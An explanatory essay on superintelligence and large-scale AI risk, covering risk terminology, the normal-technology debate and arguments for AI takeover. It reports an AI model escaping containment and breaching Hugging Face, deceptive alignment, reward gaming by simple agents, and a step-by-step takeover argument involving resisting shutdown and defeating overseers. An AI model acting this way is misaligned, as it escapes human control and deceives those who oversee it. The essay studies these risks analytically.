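# Superintelligence and large-scale AI risks: how they differ from ordinary technological risks, and how societies should weigh them against present harms

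## What do "superintelligence" and "superrisk" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top US laboratories, signed a statement calling for the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Some people believe superintelligence would bring a new class of danger, hard to predict and large enough to damage whole societies. Others think the dangers are larger versions of those that earlier technologies brought, or object that talk of extinction draws effort away from helping people whom AI harms today.

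A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. AGI and superintelligence differ in degree, but AI may improve faster in some subjects than in others. For example, a program might surpass every living mathematician and still do an ordinary office job badly.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention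 people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good was too quick to say that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can improve its own design will do so more and more slowly if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Good was also more hopeful than most of his successors, and believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records such predictions, lists as wrong.

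The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a theory of risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might die out. In his illustration, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this without hostility, because its goal leaves out everything else people care about and it has the power to pursue that goal. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". According to *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024), the book was highly influential in spreading the idea that such systems might one day take over the world.

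*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, calls this definition "provocative but fuzzy" and narrows it to the domains that bear on improving intelligence, since only those matter for an intelligence explosion. If that is right, a system could start Good's loop while still mediocre at most other things, and anyone waiting for a machine better than people at everything would notice too late.

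### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The strongest systems of December 2026 fit neither definition neatly. They work as agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps on a computer by themselves, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that models inside the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, mostly because AI agents were helping with the research. The computer scientist Ramez Naam objected that outsiders cannot verify this because the published report left out much of the detail. The same systems are less dependable on open-ended work, where no test or proof-checker can separate good results from bad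 ones, and their developers cannot yet reliably control them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model broke out of its containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

An AI system has escaped the limits its makers set, so part of the discussion is no longer hypothetical. But people have not lost control in the full sense, which would mean they could no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that matter to them.

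### Superrisk among the older terms

"Superrisk" is a rare word with no agreed definition. Here it means a hard-to-predict risk from advanced AI that could damage whole societies, possibly beyond repair. Such a risk might threaten work, the environment, relations between people or human survival.

A superrisk can arise without superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two commonly described routes to human extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a lethal pathogen. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers got a system meant for finding medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. This did not require general intelligence. The second route is an AI system that pursues its own goals against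 human interests, and writers who describe it usually assume AGI or something beyond it.

Researchers already had several terms for very large risks, and the simplest way to compare them is with two scales that Bostrom devised. In his 2002 paper, scope meant the number of people at risk, and intensity meant how badly each of them would fare. Intensity was either endurable, meaning that people could recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that the victims would be annihilated or irreversibly crippled. Bostrom used "endurable" as a technical term that covered a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either.

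He refined the scales in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Scope ran from personal through local and global to trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity, the new name for intensity, ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A car theft is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and crushing. A recession in one country is local and endurable, whereas genocide is local and crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing because it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

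| Term | Scope | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk | Global or wider | Endurable or crushing | A pandemic kills hundreds of millions of people, and the world recovers over decades |
| Existential risk | Pan-generational | Crushing | Humanity dies out |
| Societal-scale risk | A whole society or wider | No fixed level | A nuclear war devastates two neighbouring countries |
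| Systemic risk | No fixed level | No fixed level | Thousands of firms depend on one AI model, and a single fault stops them all |
| Superrisk | A whole society or wider | Endurable or crushing | AI agents shut down a country's power and payments in a way that nobody foresaw |

The terms overlap, and every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. "Societal-scale" is the loosest term, and the signatories of the 2023 statement applied it to pandemics and nuclear war. "Systemic" describes how harm spreads through connected institutions, not how much harm there is. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the academic literature, finds 13 categories of systemic risk, from problems of control and security to irreversible changes in human society. EU law has its own legal definition of the phrase. A risk can therefore be both systemic and existential.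 *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic existential risks" in which AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, each change makes the next harder to resist, and humans permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under.

"Superrisk" also differs from all of these in its criteria. Bostrom's scales sort risks by outcome alone, whereas a superrisk must also be caused by advanced AI and be hard to predict. Predictability depends on what people know at the time, so a danger could stop being a superrisk once it had been studied well, even if it remained just as deadly. This makes the category awkward, though it does identify the cases where ordinary planning has the least information to draw on.

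The scales also have faults. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the personal, local and global levels measure a harm's extent in space, while the trans-generational level measures its extent in time. A chemical spill that poisons one valley for three centuries is both local and trans-generational, so it has no single place on the scale. This objection is sound and applies to AI. A technology that ruined one small country's institutions for generations would rank low by geographic extent but high by duration. The scales also don't distinguish damage that arrives in one event (a decisive pathway) from damage that builds up from many smaller harms (an accumulative pathway).

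### Present harms and expected loss

Present harms are damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or groups. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, because a facial recognition program had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph with a shop's security footage. In early 2024, an employee at the engineering firm Arup's Hong Kong office paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals faked the faces and voices of senior colleagues. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters answered phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

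MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, lists discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud as familiar risks of AI. Its emerging risks are overreliance, the misuse of dangerous capabilities in weapons or cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The boundary between the two groups has already shifted. The breach of Hugging Face was a present harm caused by a mechanism that people had long discussed as a future danger.

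Analysts often compare a present harm with one that may never happen by calculating the expected loss of each, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a type of AI fraud is certain to cost 10,000 people $2,000 each next year. Its expected loss is $20 million. Suppose also that an AI-driven failure of the banking system would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the same year. Its expected loss is $50 million, so on this measure it is more serious than the fraud. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 instead, its expected loss falls to $5 million, and the fraud is more serious. The ranking depends on the probability of the banking failure, which nobody can work out from past cases.

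Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, splits the calculation further, defining risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it (the exposure), times the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. For extinction, the exposure becomes enormous because it can include everyone who would otherwise have lived. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, which gives at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million (10^8) lives in expectation.

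The multiplication is only as reliable as its inputs. Under deep uncertainty, when nobody can confidently list the possible outcomes or their probabilities, there may be no defensible number to use. Superrisks tend to involve this kind of uncertainty more or less by definition, because they are hard to predict.

### Why the wording matters

Most people who argue about these risks do not clearly distinguish the terms. Swoboda and colleagues found this on both sides of the debate. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, likewise switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Joy Buolamwini, another critic, moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without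 distinguishing them.

Confusing catastrophic risks with existential ones has practical consequences. The experts in the MIT survey saw a one-in-five chance, as Axios put it, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions within five years. A disaster that killed five million people would be a catastrophe, but more than 99.9 per cent of humanity would survive it. A reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean "existential" will wrongly conclude that experts put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent. Conversely, someone who finds extinction implausible may dismiss "AI catastrophe" altogether, including the much more plausible danger of an engineered pandemic. The distinction also matters for advice to governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of catastrophic and existential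 risks sometimes lead to different recommendations.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define "existential" risk. Benthall mocks the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which he takes from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asks what could be similarly bad. The answer depends on moral judgement. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) counts any risk comparable to extinction in moral significance. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation and other irreparable failures of human civilisation. Swoboda and colleagues would rather confine the word to extinction, since most of the current debate is about that. Their definition is tidier, but as long as people stayed alive, it would exclude the permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The broader definition, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects,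 includes it.

Participants also tend to merge the question of whether superrisks differ in kind from the risks of earlier technologies with the question of whether they deserve priority over present harms. Answering the first does not settle the second. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that superintelligence might arrive and might pose extreme risks, but holds that society should deal with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. By contrast, the Belgian philosopher Lode Lauwaert, one of Swoboda's co-authors, argues in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* (2025) that attention to discrimination and disinformation has distracted people from AI's large-scale dangers. Much of his case rests on continuity with the past. Technology without AI has already caused great damage, from the atomic bomb to the chemicals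 that thinned the ozone layer, so he thinks it is reasonable to expect catastrophes from technology with AI as well.

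## What would make a risk from advanced AI different in kind from an ordinary technological risk?

Civil aviation shows how societies learn to live with a dangerous technology. Engineers build in a safety margin, and American and European rules require an airliner's structure to bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of that type. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry paying passengers, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate repeated flights, until metal fatigue split the cabin open. Manufacturers have designed against such fatigue ever since.

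Financial incentives also help control ordinary technological risks. An airline owes compensation when its passengers die, so it buys insurance. Insurers can set a price because they have decades of records on how often aircraft crash and what a crash costs. This arrangement took time to build. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count early aviation, steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries where companies competed by skimping on safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

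All of this depends on conditions that people rarely need to state. Even the worst crash doesn't destroy society. Crashes are numerous and similar enough to count, and their damage stays near the wreck. Investigators survive to learn from them, and aircraft don't try to outwit inspectors. Those who put advanced AI in a separate category think at least one of these conditions would fail.

### Five proposed marks of a distinct category

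Economists studied irreversibility well before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Suppose a dam would be worth $16 million, and the valley it would flood will turn out next year to be worth either nothing or $30 million, with equal probability. The valley is worth $15 million on average, so ordinary analysis favors building the dam now. But someone who waits a year can build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves to be worth $30 million. Waiting is therefore worth $23 million on average, minus the cost of the delay.

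Bostrom made permanence part of the definition of existential risk. The usual remedies fail completely after extinction. Courts can't order compensation, for example, because nobody is left to pay or receive it. But a risk is different in kind only if the harm is enormous as well as irreversible. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, yet most such releases don't threaten anyone's survival.

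Deep uncertainty is another proposed difference. The idea goes back to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he gave the example of a champagne maker who knows roughly what proportion of bottles will burst and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight called this risk, and an insurer can price it. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such frequency is known, such as an entrepreneur's judgement about a new kind of business, which an insurer has little basis for pricing.

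Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that AI involves uncertainty rather than quantifiable risk because it can be so general. An assessor may be able to estimate hazard, exposure and vulnerability for a simple program in a controlled setting. But a general-purpose model can do tasks for which nobody trained it, so the assessor can't list its uses or identify the people exposed. Even the probability of a foreseeable misuse, such as getting a model to write malicious software, is hard to estimate before the model is in wide use. The EU's AI Act nonetheless defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, although assessors often can't estimate the probability. Zanotti and colleagues are writing about everyday AI harms, not extinction. If they are right, chatbots already involve unquantifiable uncertainty, so such uncertainty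 doesn't distinguish superintelligence from the AI that people use now.

Bostrom also argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because a society that suffers one gets no second attempt. The Comet investigators, by contrast, could learn from two crashes and from tests in a water tank. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI-caused extinction, applies the same reasoning to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. He thinks developers must succeed on the first system capable of killing everyone.

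The obvious objection is that weaker systems will fail first and less disastrously. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and stole them, the owner would shut it down, and no such system would ever reach a position of power. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will cause a catastrophe through lack of common sense, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well during testing and changes once it has more power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on like any other. The disagreement is about whether people can learn enough about strong systems from the failures of weak ones.

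The classic account of harm without limits of place or time is *Risk Society* (1986), in which the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industrial societies had begun to produce nuclear, chemical and genetic dangers that cross borders and generations. Often nobody can trace such harm to one culprit, so nobody can be held liable, and no payment could make up for it. The Chernobyl reactor exploded the same year, and the British government was still restricting sheep sales from some Welsh hill farms 25 years later because of the fallout. Beck later proposed, as a practical test, that a danger has outgrown society's power to manage it when private insurers refuse to cover it.

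The reasoning behind Beck's test is sound. Insurance pools the premiums of many people to pay the few who suffer losses in any one year, and a disaster that struck every policyholder at once would empty the pool. But insurers' refusals also depend on law and recent experience. Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave notice that they were withdrawing much of the airlines' cover for war and terrorism, although aircraft technology had not changed, and governments stepped in. Liability can also fail without a catastrophe, and in that respect social media, a familiar present harm, already fits Beck's description. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that investigators can usually tell when a faulty vehicle caused a death, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done.

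The remaining candidate for a difference in kind is that the source of harm can plan and respond. The machines Good and Bostrom described had this ability, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, emphasizes it. The group forecasts very rapid AI progress. Safety engineers often use several safeguards together. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. That calculation holds for hazards such as rust and bad weather, but an opponent can look for one method that defeats all three safeguards, or wait for a day when two are out of service.

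The AI Futures Project compares the two situations to ordinary computer security and espionage. A good password keeps out most criminals but won't stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore also check that their own staff are not working for the enemy, and in this analogy alignment serves the same purpose for AI. The comparison is fair if the system is a capable opponent, which is the point in dispute.

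In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objects to describing AI as an autonomous entity because such language distorts people's understanding and misdirects public concern. That is a useful warning about rhetoric, but the argument that AI risk differs in kind doesn't depend on AI having a mind or a will. A chess program has neither, so far as anyone knows, but it still finds a new line of attack when its opponent blocks the old one.

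### The marks applied to four dangers

The table tests each mark against three dangers that people already study and against superintelligence.

| Mark | Nuclear war | Climate change | Engineered pandemic | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Possibly, if civilisation collapses | In part: lost species do not return | Usually not for society as a whole | Yes, if people lose control for good |
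| Deeply uncertain | Mainly its probability | Mainly the extremes | Its probability and the pathogen's design | Its probability and the events themselves |
| No chance to learn from a first failure | True of an all-out war | No: warming supplies decades of data | Only for the deadliest pathogens | Disputed: weaker systems may fail differently |
| No limits of place or time | Yes | Yes | Yes in place, less so in time | Yes |
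| Source plans and responds | Enemy governments do, the weapons do not | No | Attackers do, and the pathogen evolves without planning | The technology itself would |

Other dangers share most of these features. Nuclear war comes close to having all of them, and it also involves opponents who plan. Even so, people have managed nuclear weapons for eight decades with treaties, inspections and deterrence. Familiar methods also apply to biological threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises American defences against them under prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Like an accident investigation on a very large scale, it treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in disease monitoring.

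The only feature unique to AI is that the technology itself can plan and respond. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities and citizens to lose, but nobody knows whether an equivalent threat would influence an AI system. This difference is a matter of degree. A system that plans worse than its overseers is a familiar security problem, and it becomes a new kind of danger only as its planning approaches or surpasses theirs. Superintelligence would therefore differ in kind from earlier technologies, while many other large-scale AI risks, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, would be extreme versions of existing risks.

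### Catastrophes that nobody can list

The table also gives AI an unusual form of uncertainty, in which the possible events themselves are unknown. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this in *Dark Speculation*. In Knight's sense of uncertainty, people can say what might happen but don't know the odds. For the most advanced AI, they argue, analysts cannot even list all the possible catastrophes. They call this "radical uncertainty", a term borrowed from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King.

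A drug regulator who worries that a new medicine will damage the liver may not know how often it will do so, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how much harm it does. Medicine needed more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems behind that knowledge. Climate scientists also have agreed measures, such as temperature and sea level. Nobody has an equivalent for an AI system that helps a terrorist design a weapon. Analysts can name the broad category, but they don't know what the weapon would be, how the terrorist would use it or how the losses would spread. They are also prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur.

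Carpenter and colleagues somewhat overstate the consequence. A forecaster can put a probability on "AI causes more than a million deaths by 2040" without listing every route to it, just as a person can bet that a car will break down without naming the part. But without that list, the forecaster lacks most of the basis for choosing one number over another.

Their remedy takes its model from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one of these, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium downwind. Nothing like it has ever happened there, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to work out which buildings and workers it covers in the path of the dust. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this routinely for AI, in repeated rounds:

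1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes one detailed story of an AI catastrophe. The story sets out who acts, what the AI system does and in what order.
2. The agency sends the story to a community of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how large the losses would be.
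3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk that people have either observed or imagined.
5. The agency publishes the story and the revised figure.
6. The agency writes a new story, and steps 2 to 5 begin again.

The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each round moves one event out of the unimagined group. In simplified form, the figure in step 4 is

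expected yearly loss = (*λ*₁ × *ξ*₁) + (*λ*₂ × *ξ*₂)

where *λ* is the number of catastrophes expected per year, *ξ* is the average loss from each, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for observed and imagined events. Suppose, purely for illustration, that observed types of catastrophe happen once in ten years and cost $2 billion each, while imagined ones would happen once in fifty years and cost $50 billion. The expected yearly loss is $0.2 billion plus $1 billion, or $1.2 billion. Now take an analyst who relies on history and picks up only 30 per cent of the imagined risk through casual reading. That analyst arrives at $0.5 billion and misses the other $0.7 billion.

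The mathematics proves less than it seems to, because it measures the historical analyst's error against the underwriters' figure rather than the true risk. If the underwriters have greatly exaggerated the imagined risk, the historical analyst may be closer to the truth. The model allows for mistakes by the underwriters but assumes that they average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. According to the paper, detailed stories should restrain exaggerated fears, because writing down a chain of events makes it easier to see when it is implausible. A 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gives reason to doubt this. They found that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a general statement that includes it, which it cannot be.

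The model is harder to apply to opponents that plan. It treats catastrophes as arriving at random, independently of earlier ones. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this may suit a scheming AI system, because such a system would avoid being predictable. But a schemer would also have good reason to act when defences were weakest, and if it did, the rate of catastrophe would depend on what the defenders did. The procedure is still worth trying for accidents and misuse, where it can at least help people imagine some events they had not considered. Some of the uncertainty about AI exists because little organised effort has gone into reducing it.

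### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that ordinary methods, if strengthened, can manage the risks of advanced AI. They use "normal" technology to mean one like electricity or the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They stress in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

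In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that risks come mainly from use, which spreads only as fast as institutions change. Electricity made little difference to productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned before owners saw much gain. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error on the road. If AI spreads through important work at a similar pace, Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to see failures while they are small and correct them, as it did with aircraft.

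They also reject the idea that a machine will outclass everyone. They argue that safety depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained by using tools. They expect few real-world tasks in which AI will far outperform people who use AI. Developers and users can therefore, in their view, limit the power of AI systems by familiar means: giving a program only the access it needs for its task, auditing it, stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold and making its actions reversible.

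Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observation settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, they argue, because its probability reflects how the future will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to resolve it. They think there is not yet a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate the odds of catastrophic misalignment.

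The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, so it says less about the unlikely extremes that worry their opponents. It also leaves out military AI, which they argue involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. The essay is still useful without it, but it is not a complete account of how AI could harm people.

Others have attacked the idea of superintelligence because of where it came from. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes them. Their history is incomplete, since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and where an idea came from does not determine whether it is true.

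By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had restated their position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, rank high on the first and low on the second. Defenders of existing institutions tend to do the reverse. The three researchers want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster and more efficient.

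The original 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions, whereas the new one says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These claims are compatible because control and adaptation are different tasks. But Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also call resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence.

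### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

The AI Futures Project's most effective reply is that hospitals and courts may be slow to adopt AI, but the early adopters who matter in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its own model to help develop the next one without refitting a factory and with little outside permission. Individuals can also adopt AI before their institutions do. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, which shows how widely AI has spread but not how much weight doctors gave its answers.

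The reply also argues against treating "speculative" risks as a special category. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and new facts could change their estimates, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. This seems right. The reply then gives the example of early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others thought predictions of a global disaster depended too much on unproven assumptions. Those who waited for proof lost time. The example favours the reply's case, as the reply partly acknowledges by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, but the main point still holds that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite advise acting that way, since they recommend research, monitoring and resilience.

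A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but considers two predictions from their original essay already false or soon to be. The essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are good tests, especially the one about persuasion, because superhuman persuasion would undermine any safeguard that relies on a human overseer.

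Progress in 2026 has settled some of this disagreement, since AI methods did not stall and neither side now expects them to. The breach of Hugging Face in July also weakened part of the normal-technology case. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it, but the model responsible for the breach broke out of its own developer's containment. The breach supports the claim that AI systems can get past safeguards. But it was a first failure that people survived and could study, so it does not show that people can no longer learn from accidents.

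Recent evidence about AI adoption is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they named the rate of adoption as a measure to watch. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of America's critical infrastructure, faster than anyone can put safeguards in place. Their findings are hard to reconcile with Narayanan's earlier summary, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, of society's preparation for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." But fast adoption does not imply superintelligence, and engineers already understand the danger of a power grid that depends on unreliable software.

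The central disagreement is still open. Kapoor and colleagues report a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Solving famous mathematical problems does not close that gap, because proofs are the clearest example of checkable work. Planning against human opponents in a changing world, the one feature unique to AI risk, is also open-ended, so it depends on an ability that these tests have only begun to measure. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

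## Would the damage come in one event or build up gradually?

An AI system would have to plan against people to seize control from them, but AI could help ruin a society without any such plan. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive pathway, in which a very capable AI causes one sudden and irreversible disaster, from an accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. Most writers on AI and extinction have had the decisive pathway in mind. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, wrote in 2020 that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Work on today's AI harms would do little to prevent a catastrophe if all catastrophes took that form, but some of it would help prevent one if catastrophes can also build up gradually.

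### The argument for a sudden takeover

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that a superintelligence would escape human control. Each of its four main steps depends on a disputable premise.

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so the system ends up with a goal that differs from theirs. The premise is that better training will not close this gap, even for a system that understands what its developers meant.
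2. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because resources help with most tasks and a system that has stopped achieves nothing. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The premise is that the system will act on such reasons even at great cost to people.
3. The system's abilities rise quickly, perhaps through the intelligence explosion that Good described, and overtake those of its overseers. The premise is that improvements do not become much harder to find as the system advances.
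4. People notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, but it has foreseen this and they fail. The premise is that greater intelligence brings enough practical power to defeat the people who control the electricity, computers and weapons.

Simple systems already show how hard it is to specify a goal. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping as few dry tomato plants in view as possible, and it put a bucket over its head. A badly chosen reward caused that failure, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was put in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

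Rapid improvement is the least essential step, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version of the argument without it. In his version, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe agents then seek power over people, and the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost control. A slow rise in ability would give people more time to notice mistakes, but that would not help if they kept deploying the systems anyway.

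### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the second step. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but argues that this does not show the agent will pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The takeover argument works only if AI systems lack such scruples almost entirely.

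Slight misalignment is therefore not enough. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad says that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree needed, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, understand a good deal about morality. In a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

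That test is weak evidence because the answer shows only that the model can tell what people consider wrong, not how it would act with real tools and a reward for success. Thorstad himself notes that a system intent on disempowering people would have no reason to tell them.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, measures the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might care about:

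power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction keeps the total finite as *γ* approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer.

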